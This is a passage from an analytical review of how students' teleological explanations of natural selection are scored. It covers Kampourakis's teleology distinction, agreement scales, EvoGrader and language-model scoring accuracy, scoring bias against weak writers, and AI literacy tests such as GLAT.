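Kampourakis disputes that teleological reasoning is itself a mistake, an assumption behind the arguments so far about how to detect it. In his view the mistake is to assume design, and an explanation can refer to purpose without doing so. He includes his own earlier work among the studies that used "teleological" as a name for students' misconceptions.

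His reasoning for the beetles runs as follows:

1. The beetles in a brown environment are brown.
2. Brown colour conceals them.
3. Concealment is an advantage, because it protects them from predators.
4. Selection therefore favours brown beetles.
5. So concealment is the cause of brown colour in the population.

If the fifth step is right, it is literally true that the beetles are brown in order to hide, provided "in order to hide" refers to the concealment of earlier beetles. By the same reasoning, "we have a heart in order to pump blood" can correctly explain why we have hearts.

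The statement that the beetles are brown in order to hide can also express design teleology, which Kampourakis divides into two versions. In the external version, God or Nature intended the beetles to hide and made them brown. In the internal version, the beetles turned brown because they needed or intended to hide.

Kampourakis reports an older objection from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who argued that traits don't evolve because of their functions. The legs of slow and fast cheetahs have the same function, so the function can't explain why the fast ones took over. Selection depends on how well each variant performs. Kampourakis answers that a function can explain a trait if it actually had a causal influence, through a predictable process. Cummins's point improves the wording of the explanation but makes little difference to scoring, because an answer that says faster cheetahs caught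 more prey and left more cubs satisfies both philosophers, whatever phrase it begins with.

Barnes and colleagues write that an explanation by natural selection has no implicit goal or purpose, while Kampourakis thinks that such an explanation is teleological in a legitimate sense. They agree about the biology, so this is largely a dispute over the word "teleological". It affects scoring because a rubric with a category of that name would produce different results depending on whose definition the scorers used. Hammann and Nehm (2020) also discuss whether students' teleological explanations are problematic, and present the design stance as Kampourakis's answer.

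His case is weaker for students who explain traits by need. He says they implicitly assume design, but they could have something else in mind. Nehm and Schonfeld's Participant R, who thought DDT had strengthened the mosquitoes' immune systems, was reasoning from how bodies respond to poison. He was wrong about inheritance, but nothing he said required a designer. The answer should still be scored as a misconception, but "design" may be the wrong name for it.

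Kampourakis adds that the statement about hearts is a legitimate explanation only if the speaker makes the evolutionary causes explicit. An answer that describes past selection meets this condition. The ambiguous cheetah answer is one short sentence that neither gives the evolutionary causes nor appeals to design, so his distinction doesn't settle how to score it.

### A rubric based on the cause

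Scorers applying the distinction would have to ignore the phrase "in order to" and look at how the answer links the benefit to the trait. The cheetah answers show that they would need to check this separately for the trait's origin and its spread, since a student may be right about why fast cheetahs became common and wrong about where the first ones came from. This can be easy to miss in Kampourakis's examples, because the beetles in his design teleology example mutate for a purpose, while those in his selection teleology example are already brown or green at the start.

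| Answer | Where did the faster cheetahs come from? | Why did they become common? |
|---|---|---|
| Need as cause | Need | Need |
| Past selection | Existing variation, with no cause given | They left more young |
| Mixed | Need | They left more young |
| Ambiguous | Not stated | Not stated |

For each column, scorers would choose among an outside intention, the organism's own need or wish, an accepted biological cause, and "not stated". The "not stated" category is the main improvement on a rubric with only 1 and 0, because scorers would not have to count an unclear answer as a misconception or give the student credit for an explanation she hasn't given.

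The category would also be large, because many answers are short. Researchers could shrink it by asking a follow-up question such as "How did catching prey lead to cheetahs being fast?" Nehm and colleagues' software shows that a computer can pick out a word and ask about it while the student is still at the screen. The follow-up has to be neutral. Asking whether the need caused the change or whether faster cheetahs survived more often would give away the answer.

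A second kind of follow-up could ask about a useful trait that an animal lacks. Kampourakis suggests asking why dolphins have no gills, to show students that design explanations are insufficient. The question could also be used in a test. A student who thinks that animals have whatever they need can explain why sharks have gills, but has trouble explaining why dolphins, which also live underwater, have none. A student who uses "in order to" as shorthand for selection can say that dolphins inherited lungs from ancestors on land. This is only a proposal. Kampourakis says that researchers still have to find out whether students can understand the difference between the two kinds of teleology, and a trial would be needed to show that scorers can apply the distinction consistently.

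### Asking people to accept or reject purpose statements

Researchers can avoid scoring essays by asking people whether they agree with statements about purpose. In an early study described by Kampourakis, the psychologist Frank Keil asked children aged seven and eight to choose between two explanations for why plants and emeralds are green. One was that being green helps there be more plants or emeralds, and the other was that they are made of tiny green parts. Most children chose the first explanation for plants and the second for emeralds.

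The children's teleological choice for plants wasn't a mistake. Green chlorophyll lets plants use the energy in light, so being green does help there to be more plants. The statement about tiny green parts is also true of plants. Scoring the teleological choice as an error would penalise the children for seeing a real difference between living things and stones.

Barnes and colleagues used an agreement scale with students in a semester-long course on evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to health and disease. The students rated three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and their average was their score for teleological reasoning:

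- "Natural selection shapes health and longevity."
- "Natural selection shapes healthy inclinations."
- Evolutionary changes "arise in response to the needs of organisms" to adapt to their environment.

The researchers took these from a longer list of misconceptions that students had voiced in earlier years of the course. Only the third statement mentions need. The other two are meant to detect the belief that selection aims at health, when it favours any inherited trait that increases reproduction, even one that shortens life. But a careful biologist could agree that selection "shapes" longevity, since it affects how long animals live without aiming to prolong their lives. Agreement with any of the three statements is also scored as a mistake, so a student who tends to agree with statements in general will seem to think more teleologically than she does.

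At the start of the course, 190 students took the survey. On average, they agreed with the statements fairly strongly (3.78) and answered 13.9 of the 20 CINS questions correctly. Students who agreed more tended to do worse on the CINS. The correlation was −0.295 (95% interval roughly −0.16 to −0.42), which corresponds to about 9% of the variance in scores.

Short and inconsistent tests weaken correlations. Cronbach's alpha was 0.60 for the three statements and 0.71 for the CINS. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

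−0.295 / √(0.60 × 0.71) = −0.45

So the underlying relationship could be moderately strong. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and similar wording in the statements and the CINS distractors could make those errors related.

Over the semester, agreement fell from 3.80 to 2.44, and the average CINS score rose from 14.1 to 16.4 among students who took the test both times. Agreement with the statements at the end of the course still predicted a lower final CINS score (β = −0.24) after Barnes and colleagues adjusted for the first CINS score, acceptance of evolution, religiosity, previous exposure to evolution and two facts about the students' parents. Among students who were alike on these measures, each additional point on the agreement scale went with a final score about 0.8 of a question lower. Acceptance of evolution did not significantly predict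 the final score.

This analysis can't establish the claim in the paper's title that teleological reasoning affects students' ability to learn natural selection. The students rated the statements on the same day as they took the final CINS, so learning more during the course may have led them to reject the statements, rather than teleological reasoning limiting what they learned. Ratings from the start of the course would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't list them among the early measures that correlated significantly with the final CINS score. Barnes and colleagues say that the field still needs validated measures of teleological reasoning.

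Relating such a scale to the CINS is also somewhat circular. A student who agrees that evolutionary change arises in response to need will naturally choose "mutations occur to meet the needs of the population", so one belief counts against the student on both measures. *The impact of direct challenges to student endorsement of teleological reasoning* avoids this by scoring the CINS without "six teleological questions". These are presumably questions 4, 6, 8, 13, 19 and 20, the six whose wrong options mention need or intention. Leaving them out removes the overlap, but it also removes both questions on each of three concepts: change in a population, the origin of variation and the origin of species. In the 2002 trial, students averaged 26% on those six questions and 55% on the other 14.

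## Scoring written answers by machine, 2009 to 2026

Scoring one ACORNS answer by hand for nine ideas takes about four minutes, so few teachers of large courses can use written tests. Researchers first tried to automate the scoring by writing lists of words for software to find. Later they had software learn rules from answers people had already scored. Most recently they have given the scoring guide to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and asked it to mark the answers.

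### From word lists to learned weights

A word list for variation might contain "mutation", "genetic change" and "change in DNA", and any answer with one of these phrases would be credited with that key concept. Nehm and Haertig used rules of this kind to score explanations of natural selection with a commercial program, SPSS Text Analytics, in a study published in 2012. Ha, Nehm and colleagues (2011) reported in *Applying Computerized-Scoring Models of Written Biological Explanations across Courses and Colleges* that these scores were as precise as those of trained biologists, but that all the answers came from one university. In *What Are They Thinking?*, Haudek, Prevost and colleagues (2012) used software to analyse students' explanations of acid–base chemistry.

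Writing a list is slow because students express the same idea in many ways. They write "survived better", "some live and some die" and many other phrases for unequal survival. The list also needs rules for exceptions such as "no mutation was involved", where the right word appears but is negated.

The alternative is supervised machine learning, in which software works out from scored answers which words predict the scores. Moharreri and colleagues describe the steps for their program EvoGrader:

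1. The program splits each answer into words and ignores their order. For some ideas it also counts pairs of neighbouring words, such as "passing on".
2. It usually drops very common words such as "the", and it reduces related words to a shared stem, so that "adapting" and "adaptation" both count as "adapt".
3. It counts how often each remaining word occurs in the answer.
4. It gives each word a weight, and adjusts the weights until its scores for the training answers match the human scores closely enough.
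5. For a new answer, it combines the weights of the words and scores the idea 1 (present) or 0 (absent).

Suppose that a program scoring answers for unequal survival gives "surviv" a weight of 0.9, "reproduc" 0.7 and "need" −0.3, and credits an answer with the concept if its total is above 1. The answer "Only the spiny cacti survived to reproduce" totals 1.6 and correctly gets credit. But "The cacti needed spines to survive and reproduce, so they all grew them" totals 1.3 and also gets credit, although it doesn't say that some cacti outlived others. The program adds up weights without interpreting the sentence, though a real model has weights for hundreds of words, and the other weights will often correct such a mistake.

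### Taking a model to another class

A model trained on one class may do badly in another where students use different words. Ha and colleagues tested this with non-majors at Ohio State University and with both non-majors and biology majors at Michigan State University. The students had explained changes in shrews, snails, fish and flies, and two biologists had scored the answers for five key concepts, agreeing closely (kappas of at least 0.988). They trained the software on 500 answers from one group and had it score 500 from another, for all six pairings of training group and test group.

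The models for variation, inheritance and limited resources reached kappas above 0.80 in every combination. Those for competition and unequal survival did so in only two tests out of 12. (That makes 20 successes in 30 tests, though the paper also gives the total as 18.)

Competition was hard to score because only about 10 of the 500 answers in a training set mentioned it, so the software had few examples to learn from. Unequal survival was common but hard to score because students expressed it in many ways. Kappa was nearly 0.80 between the Ohio non-majors and the Michigan State majors, and about 0.60 when either group was paired with the Michigan State non-majors. Accuracy fell as far between the two Michigan State groups as it did between universities, so the change of university was not the real problem.

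The researchers attributed the loss to vocabulary. The word "differential", as in "differential survival", appeared 12 times in the 500 answers from the Michigan non-majors, three times in those from Ohio and once in those from the Michigan majors. They suggest that students may copy their lecturers' phrases. But those 12 uses can explain only a small part of the loss. If 60% of answers contain the concept, a fall in kappa from 0.80 to 0.60 means about 48 more mistakes in 500 answers.

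Training on 1,056 answers instead of 500 raised kappa in nine out of ten tests, though usually only slightly. Kappa for unequal survival was still only 0.69 in one group.

Ha and colleagues also read the answers that the software scored incorrectly. It had failed to recognize misspellings such as "servive" and rare phrases such as "mutant gene". It also made errors because it ignored word order. One student wrote that flies had to lose their wings "to survive" and, in the next sentence, that the wings were "no longer needed". The software combined "survive" and "longer" and gave credit for unequal survival, even though the student had explained the loss by need.

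### EvoGrader's training and tests

EvoGrader, which went online in 2014, is a free website that uses the same approach with far more training data. Moharreri and colleagues used 10,270 answers from 2,978 people, who ranged from non-majors to professors of evolutionary science. They built a separate model for each of the six key concepts and three misconceptions in the shorter ACORNS rubric. To check each model, they trained it on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the other tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. They required 90% agreement with the human scores and a kappa of 0.8.

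For five of the nine ideas, they also removed training answers that the model had misclassified and retrained it on the rest. They say that the usual causes were wrong human scores and spelling errors, but that in many cases the cause was unclear. Removing wrongly scored answers improves the training data, but removing answers because they are hard to classify makes the model look better than it is, so the tests on new answers are a more reliable measure of its accuracy.

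To use the site, a teacher uploads a spreadsheet of answers to any of 86 ACORNS questions. The results are usually ready within an hour. The site scores each idea in each answer as 0 or 1 and classifies the answer's model as scientific, mixed, mistaken or absent. Charts show how common each idea is in the class and which ideas students use together.

Moharreri and colleagues tested EvoGrader on 1,100 new answers to ACORNS questions, all from one university. They also tested it on 1,100 answers to another researcher's question about the evolution of orchid leaves, from students at 59 institutions. The table gives the share of ACORNS answers containing each idea and the kappa between EvoGrader's scores and the human scores.

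| Idea | Share of ACORNS answers | Kappa, ACORNS | Kappa, orchid question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 35.3% | 0.903 | 0.822 |
| Inheritance | 14.7% | 0.879 | 0.852 |
| Competition | 1.6% | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Limited resources | 20.5% | 0.944 | 0.806 |
| Unequal survival | 46.2% | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| Non-adaptive ideas | 3.0% | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Need/goal | 22.8% | 0.849 | 0.871 |
| Use/disuse | 4.1% | 0.848 | 0.653 |
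| Adapt/acclimation | 10.6% | 0.718 | 0.651 |

On the ACORNS questions, EvoGrader agreed with the human scorers about as well as two trained people agree with each other, except on adapt/acclimation. It put 88.4% of these answers in the same model category as the human scorers did, so about one student in nine would get the wrong diagnosis. EvoGrader agreed less well with the human scorers on the orchid question, mainly in detecting two of the misconceptions.

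The low kappa for adapt/acclimation is more likely due to the double meaning of "adapt" than to the idea's rarity, since a program that counts words has little information to distinguish an adapting individual from an adapting population. Moharreri and colleagues attribute the low kappa partly to rarity, but that can't be the main reason, because three of the other ideas are rarer and have higher kappas.

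### Kappa and a rare idea

Competition appears in so few answers that percentage agreement says almost nothing about how well a program detects it. By the published percentages, 18 of the 1,100 ACORNS answers contained it. A program that never reported competition would be right about the other 1,082 and so agree with the human scorers 98.4% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 98.4%, because a scorer who always says "no" will match the human "no" in 98.4% of answers whatever the students wrote. Kappa is therefore zero:

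κ = (0.984 − 0.984) / (1 − 0.984) = 0

EvoGrader found 17 of the 18 answers and reported competition nowhere else. It disagreed with the human scorers on one answer, so the observed agreement is 99.91%. The human scorers said "yes" to 1.64% of answers and EvoGrader to 1.55%, and with those rates they would agree on 96.87% by chance:

κ = (0.9991 − 0.9687) / (1 − 0.9687) = 0.97

The two programs differ by only 1.5 percentage points in agreement, but one finds nearly every mention of competition and the other finds none.

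With so few cases, a handful of answers can also change kappa a lot. If EvoGrader had found 14 of the 18 instead of 17, agreement would have fallen only from 99.9% to 99.6%, but kappa would have fallen from 0.97 to 0.87. The 95% interval for the share it finds runs from about 73% to nearly 100%. The perfect kappa for non-adaptive ideas on the orchid question means even less, because only one of the 1,100 answers contained such an idea.

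Competition seems easy to detect once the software has enough examples, since students nearly always use "compete" or a related word. Each training set of 500 in 2011 had about 10 examples. If competition was equally rare in EvoGrader's training data, that data would have had about 160.

Appeals to need are much more common, and the figures for them are more reliable. Human scorers marked need/goal in 251 of the 1,100 answers. EvoGrader marked it in 245, including 219 of the same answers. It missed 32 and wrongly marked 26, for a kappa of 0.849. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in the overall rate, which is 22.3% by EvoGrader and 22.8% by human scorers. A teacher looking only at the rate for the whole class would hardly notice that 58 students had the wrong mark.

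EvoGrader's scoring errors don't always cancel out. On the orchid question, human scorers marked adapt/acclimation in 107 answers and EvoGrader marked it in only 59, so a teacher relying on EvoGrader would think the misconception was about half as common as it was.

### Questions outside the training data

In *Comparing Human and Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended Student Responses*, Wiser and colleagues tried EvoGrader on two questions of their own. One was how microbes evolve resistance to an antibiotic, and the other was how biologists would explain the loss of a toxin in a mushroom. Students in an introductory course answered before and after teaching, giving 68 answers to the first question and 72 to the second.

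Across all nine ideas, kappa was 0.63 for the antibiotic question and 0.55 for the mushroom question, well below the figures from the developers' own tests. For misconceptions in the antibiotic answers, kappa was 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance with so few answers. EvoGrader reported only five misconceptions in the whole set.

Part of the gap comes from different scoring rules. The human scorers gave no credit for key concepts that didn't address the question, but EvoGrader has no such rule and no way to check. For example, one student explained how a mushroom would become poisonous when the question was about losing the poison. A teacher would probably agree with the human scorers.

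Wiser and colleagues recommend using EvoGrader to guide teaching rather than to grade students, and its developers say they did not build it for high-stakes tests. A teacher who wants to use a new question should first score a sample of answers by hand, because the published kappas come from other questions.

### Comparing machine scores with interviews

All these tests compare software with people who read the same written answers. The interview study by Beggrow and colleagues (2014) instead compared software scores with interviews. For its 104 students, machine-learning scores of written explanations were closer to the interviews than multiple-choice scores were.

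This is better evidence that machine scores reflect understanding than another high kappa would be, because the interviewers could ask students what they meant. However, the interviewers also used ACORNS questions.

### Language models against EvoGrader

A language model can mark answers without any scored examples, so in principle a teacher could give it a scoring guide for any question and get results the same day. In *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations*, Pan and Nehm (2025) tested how well this works on 1,000 of undergraduates' ACORNS answers that experts had already scored.

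The researchers compared EvoGrader with models from three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For each of the nine ideas, the prompt included the words "You are a helpful teacher assistant to help grade a test", the ACORNS rubric's text about that idea, and the format for the result. Every model got the same prompts. Scoring 1,000 answers on all nine ideas produced 9,000 scores.

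GPT-4o made 703 mistakes and EvoGrader made 160. At those rates, a course in which 300 students each answer two questions would get about 420 wrong scores from GPT-4o and 96 from EvoGrader. The table gives the share of scores that matched the experts' scores. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Scorer | Matching scores |
|---|---|
| EvoGrader | 98.2% |
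| GPT-4o | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 84.7% |
| *A scorer that never reports any idea* | *about 82%* |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 72.5% |

The row in italics is an estimate, not a result from the study. It assumes that the nine ideas were as common in these answers as in EvoGrader's 2014 test, where each idea was absent from 82% of answers on average. If so, a program that always answers "no" would be 82% accurate, which is slightly worse than the best Llama model and better than the other three. An accuracy of 80% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because most of the ideas are rare.

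GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 83% to 99.8% across the nine ideas, and on three of them it agreed with the experts as well as experts agree with each other. The language models generally did better on key concepts than on misconceptions. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, correctly scored the key concepts of inheritance in 94.5% of answers and variation in 92.4%, but the misconceptions of need in only 48.5% and adapt/acclimation in 30.7%. If about one answer in ten contained adapt/acclimation, as in 2014, Gemma must have marked it present when it was absent in more than half of all answers.

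Pan and Nehm think the models had seen little student writing of this kind in training, and that much published writing about evolution is ambiguous or misleading. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

The comparison may also overstate EvoGrader's accuracy. Its models were trained on ACORNS answers scored with the same rubric, and the paper does not report whether the 1,000 test answers were excluded from the training set. In the 2014 test on new answers, EvoGrader's error rates add up to about 283 mistakes per 1,000 answers, compared with 160 here. Even 283 is far fewer than GPT-4o's 703.

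The language models, however, had only basic prompts. Pan and Nehm spent months on prompting without matching EvoGrader on any of the nine ideas, but they didn't show the models scored sample answers, have them reason step by step, or train them further on student answers. They limit their claim to the prompts they tried and don't conclude that language models can't match EvoGrader.

### Cost, privacy and repeatability

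GPT-4o took 9 to 14 minutes to score 1,000 answers for one idea, or about 1.5 to 2 hours for all nine. The smallest Llama 3 model averaged 50 minutes per idea, and the largest Llama 3.1 model averaged 80. EvoGrader usually finishes within an hour. These differences matter to a researcher who wants to try 20 versions of a prompt, but they hardly matter to a teacher, because a person would need about 67 hours to score the same 1,000 answers.

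Preparing a machine to score answers takes more work than running it. EvoGrader is free to use, but its training answers took about 685 hours to score, and a similar program for genetics would need another large collection of scored answers. With a language model, the work shifts to writing and testing prompts, and the provider charges for use. This requires less human scoring, but someone still has to score a sample of answers by hand to find out whether the prompts work.

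Pan and Nehm removed students' names before giving their answers to commercial models, but they object that the writing still became the property of the companies behind those models. They think EvoGrader avoids this problem, but its users also upload answers to a website, which runs on Amazon's servers, so a school would want to check the terms of either service. The most private choice is to run an open model on the school's own computer. Pan and Nehm ran two small models this way, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and both were much less accurate than GPT-4o.

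EvoGrader has a clearer advantage in repeatability, because it always gives the same answer the same score. Researchers have used it for more than a decade to track what students learn from year to year. A language model can score the same answer differently on different runs, and its provider can update or withdraw it. Suppose appeals to need fell from 25% of answers to 18% over three years. If the model changed in that time, a teacher couldn't tell whether the students had improved or the scoring had changed. Fixing the model's random choices helps over a few weeks, and keeping a copy of an open model would help for longer.

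### Newer models in 2026

Studies from 2026 cover somewhat newer models, but not on natural selection. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini on a physics question. They had 116 answers, in German, from ninth-grade pupils in Hamburg. The question was why two astronauts in space can hear each other only when their helmets touch. (Sound can't travel through empty space, but it can travel through the helmets.)

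An expert had graded each explanation 0, 1 or 2 for understanding. GPT-4.1 gave the same grade 72.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 74.4%. Nine programs that the researchers trained on the expert's grades matched them between 67.2% and 78.4% of the time. On this question, the language models did about as well as the trained programs without any training on scored answers. However, the trained programs had only about a hundred answers to learn from, compared with EvoGrader's 10,270. These percentages are also not comparable with GPT-4o's 92.2%, because three grades leave more room for disagreement than a yes or no.

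*GenAI-Enhanced Automated Scoring of Scientific Explanation Open-Ended Responses Using Learning Progression Rubrics*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that a language model did well when its prompt contained sample answers and a rubric with a single overall grade. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was above 0.65. Results varied from part to part with rubrics that, like the ACORNS rubric, score each part of an explanation separately. The abstract covers one question, calls the results preliminary and does not name the model.

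OpenAI has released much more capable models since GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and they may make fewer mistakes. Someone would have to repeat the ACORNS comparison with these models to find out whether EvoGrader still leads.

### Students who write less well

A program that scores words could penalise students who understand natural selection but write badly, though the evidence on spelling is fairly reassuring. Ha and Nehm found that English learners' misspellings did not bias EvoGrader, and Feser and Tschisgale cite two more studies in which spelling and small grammatical errors had little systematic effect on trained programs. Even if a program misses "servive" in a particular answer, other words often indicate the same idea.

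Apart from any differences in spelling, second-language writers may use simpler words than native speakers, or build sentences that are rare in the training answers. *AI in biology education assessment* (Nehm, 2024) reviews ten years of work on EvoGrader and lists characteristics of English learners among the things that affect EvoGrader's performance, along with how lecturers speak and how tired students are. Results for language models conflict. Feser and Tschisgale cite one study that found them equally accurate for native and non-native writers, and another in which they gave more weight to language than human scorers did.

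In the physics study, the expert graded each explanation for understanding and also rated its vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation. Feser and Tschisgale could therefore address the problem more directly, by comparing answers that showed the same understanding but differed in how well the pupils wrote.

All 11 scoring methods, including both language models, were more likely to grade an explanation too low if its language was weak. Each one-point drop in language quality multiplied the odds of too low a grade, rather than a correct one, by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the method. If one answer in ten were graded too low and the rest correctly, a one-point drop would raise the share graded too low to about 13% to 30%. Only two of the methods also tended to grade well-written answers too high.

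The effect was in the same direction for all 11 methods, but this is weaker evidence than 11 separate confirmations would be, because every method scored the same 116 answers. The effect was statistically significant for only five of the methods. Some estimates also rest on very few cases. For example, one method graded only about seven pupils too low.

The expert's grades are also open to question. A second expert who graded about a third of the answers agreed closely, but both may have been generous in guessing what poor writers meant. If so, some of the machines' apparent bias would come from not making the same guesses. Feser and Tschisgale acknowledge that their reference grades are not definitive, and recommend experiments that change an explanation's language but keep its ideas the same. Such an experiment would be easy to run with ACORNS answers and would show whether the problem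 extends to English and to natural selection.

*Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (Yang, Latif and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. The researchers fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on 7,626 answers that pupils in Beijing gave to seven science questions. It was accurate overall, but it tended to overrate weak answers with complex sentences and underrate strong answers with simple reasoning. A student who explains natural selection correctly in one plain sentence could lose credit in the same way.

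Having a teacher check the scores is a sensible but incomplete precaution. Feser and Tschisgale point out that science teachers, like the program, tend to underrate students who write badly, so both may make the same mistake. They suggest having software flag poorly written answers and remind the teacher to judge the ideas separately from the language, but nobody has yet shown that the reminder works.

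### Agreement is not validity

A high kappa shows that a program's scores agree closely with those its human scorers would give. If those scorers consistently misread students' answers, the program will repeat their errors faster and for many more students.

The dispute over "need" makes this a practical problem. Two copies of EvoGrader, one trained on strict scorers' ratings and the other on lenient scorers' ratings, could each reach a kappa of 0.85 with their own scorers and still score answers containing "in order to" differently. For the same reason, some of GPT-4o's 703 "mistakes" may be defensible readings of ambiguous answers.

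Human scores also vary in quality. *ARGUE-TIRA*, a paper on essay scoring, notes that in one widely used collection of essays the weighted kappa between human scorers ranges from about 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the essay task. A program that matches human scores from the low end of that range is matching unreliable scores.

Researchers have mostly decided for themselves how much error is acceptable. Pan and Nehm cite a review that found a median kappa of 0.72 between computer and human scores, which its reviewers took as a sign of success. Pan and Nehm argue that teachers and parents should help set the standard, since a parent may not think that saving a teacher's time justifies hundreds of extra mistakes. The acceptable amount of error should also depend on how the scores are used, because a wrong score matters much more when it lowers a student's grade than when it slightly changes a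 chart of the class's misconceptions.

To find out whether a scoring rule is right, researchers need evidence from outside the scoring, such as interviews or follow-up questions about what a student meant.

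## What existing tests of AI knowledge ask about training

A new test of how training shapes AI models would be of little use if an existing test already covered the subject. Several research groups have developed measures of "AI literacy", which usually means the ability to judge AI systems, communicate with them and use them. In most of these measures, people rate their own ability. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Lintner that found 13 such questionnaires and only three tests with right and wrong answers. More tests have appeared since then.

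### Self-ratings and test scores

A questionnaire is a poor substitute for a test if people misjudge what they know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The teachers rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" from 1 to 5. They also answered multiple-choice questions set in everyday teaching situations. One question was about "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's choice of words more random, and the teachers had to pick the task that called for a high one. (The answer was brainstorming new designs for characters in a game.)

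The researchers grouped the self-ratings into four scores and the test answers into three. All 12 correlations between the two sets were weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between rated and tested knowledge of concepts, and even there the two scores shared only about 6% of their variance. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures doesn't change the picture much:

0.24 / √(0.77 × 0.72) = 0.32

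Part of the gap may arise because the two measures cover different things. For example, the questionnaire included the statement "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which describes a habit rather than knowledge. Still, teachers' confidence did not predict their scores well.

The researchers sorted the teachers into six groups. One group (43 teachers) rated themselves high but scored low, and another (59 teachers) rated themselves low but had near-average scores. "High" and "low" are relative to the other teachers in the study, so the groupings don't show that anyone misjudged her ability in absolute terms. When the researchers analysed teachers with and without earlier AI instruction separately, they found overestimation only among those who had received some. A short course might raise confidence faster than knowledge, but a survey taken at a single time can't establish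 that.

Jin and colleagues compared how well students' self-ratings and scores on their own 20-question Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) predicted performance on a task done with a chatbot. In the task, 83 students of medicine, nursing and related subjects interpreted charts of nurses' work. Among students who were equally good at reading charts and had done equally well without the chatbot, a GLAT score one standard deviation higher went with a task score 0.22 of a standard deviation higher. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Students' ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did not significantly predict their performance (the estimate was −0.16).

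### Machine learning in the university and school tests

In *What do university students know about Artificial Intelligence?*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel (2023) presented one of the first AI knowledge tests with right and wrong answers. They based it on a list of AI competencies that Long and Magerko published in 2020, before ChatGPT. They updated the test after ChatGPT's release, and it now has 27 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task.

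*Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,465 university students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, who were not a representative sample of any of the three countries. Cronbach's alpha was 0.74. The team had also checked whether any questions favoured one country or gender among students of equal ability, and concluded that the test was fair in both respects. Few of the natural selection tests have evidence of this kind.

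Judging by the labels that Hornberger and colleagues give their questions, seven of the 28 concern how a system learns. These labels are:

- Supervised and unsupervised learning
- Iterative process
- Steps in supervised learning
- Training and test data
- Learning from data
- Learning from user data
- Representativeness of data

An eighth question, labelled "Optimization", may belong with them. EvoGrader learned from scored answers through supervised learning, and a program can learn to recognise dogs from labelled photographs in the same way. A student who knows this can explain why a program trained on photographs of only one breed may fail to recognise others. This is valuable knowledge about data and accuracy, but it doesn't tell the student how training affects what a chatbot does when, for example, a user asks it for praise.

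The same paper introduces a ten-question version that takes under five minutes. Of the seven questions on learning, it keeps the two on supervised learning and the one on whether data are representative. Its alpha is only 0.61, and Hornberger and colleagues recommend it for comparing groups, not for judging individuals. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the short and long versions, but this is inflated because the ten questions count towards both scores. Two separate tests of the same ability with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.61 would correlate at no more than about √(0.74 × 0.61), or 0.67.

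*Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* (Zhang, Perry and Lee, 2024) describes the AI-CI, a 20-question test for younger pupils. Two of its four topics are about learning, one covering the general ideas of machine learning and the other supervised learning. The developers consulted panels of experts, watched pupils learning about AI, interviewed pupils about their answers, and then gave the test to 981 middle school students. Researchers have built good tests of natural selection in much the same way. The emphasis on supervised learning suits the age group, since a class can train a simple image classifier and see what happens when the examples are bad, but it leaves little room for how developers shape a chatbot's behaviour.

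### How Jin and colleagues built GLAT

GLAT is the most useful of these tests for judging what existing questions cover, because its developers published the wording of all 25 draft questions and the share of students who answered each correctly.

The team read 19 sources, including journal articles, reports from bodies such as UNESCO and teaching material from AI companies. From these they listed 25 concepts and wrote one question on each. Two researchers revised the questions, and specialists in generative AI, educational psychology and testing reviewed them. The researchers meant the wrong options to reflect "common misconceptions or logical errors", but wrote them without first collecting students' own explanations, whereas the developers of the CINS had started from students' written answers.

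In a pilot, 200 university students answered the 25 questions and rated the test's relevance, coverage and clarity. The average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, which Jin and colleagues treat as strong evidence that the content is valid. But students who are still learning about generative AI can't judge whether a test covers what matters, even if they can judge whether its questions are clear.

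The team then dropped the five questions that were worst at separating strong students from weak ones. On average, the pilot students had answered 67% of the remaining 20 correctly. Another 355 students took the final version, and alpha was 0.80. The test was most precise for students somewhat below average, so it is better at finding people who need a basic course than at distinguishing between those who have already taken one.

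### The questions about training on GLAT

Five of the 20 questions involve training or training data. (The correct definition of generative AI in question 1 also mentions learning from existing data, but a student can recognise it without knowing anything about how the learning works.) The last column gives the share of pilot students who answered correctly.

| Question | Idea about training | Mainly about | Correct |
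|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A model can do a task without training for that particular task ("zero-shot learning") | Data and accuracy | 58% |
| 12 | Regular updates to a chatbot's training data can correct outdated answers | Data and accuracy | 73% |
| 17 | A model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date | Data and accuracy | 61% |
| 21 | A model that screens job applicants can repeat biases in past hiring data | Behaviour | 69% |
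| 25 | A model can output private information from its training data | Behaviour | 60% |

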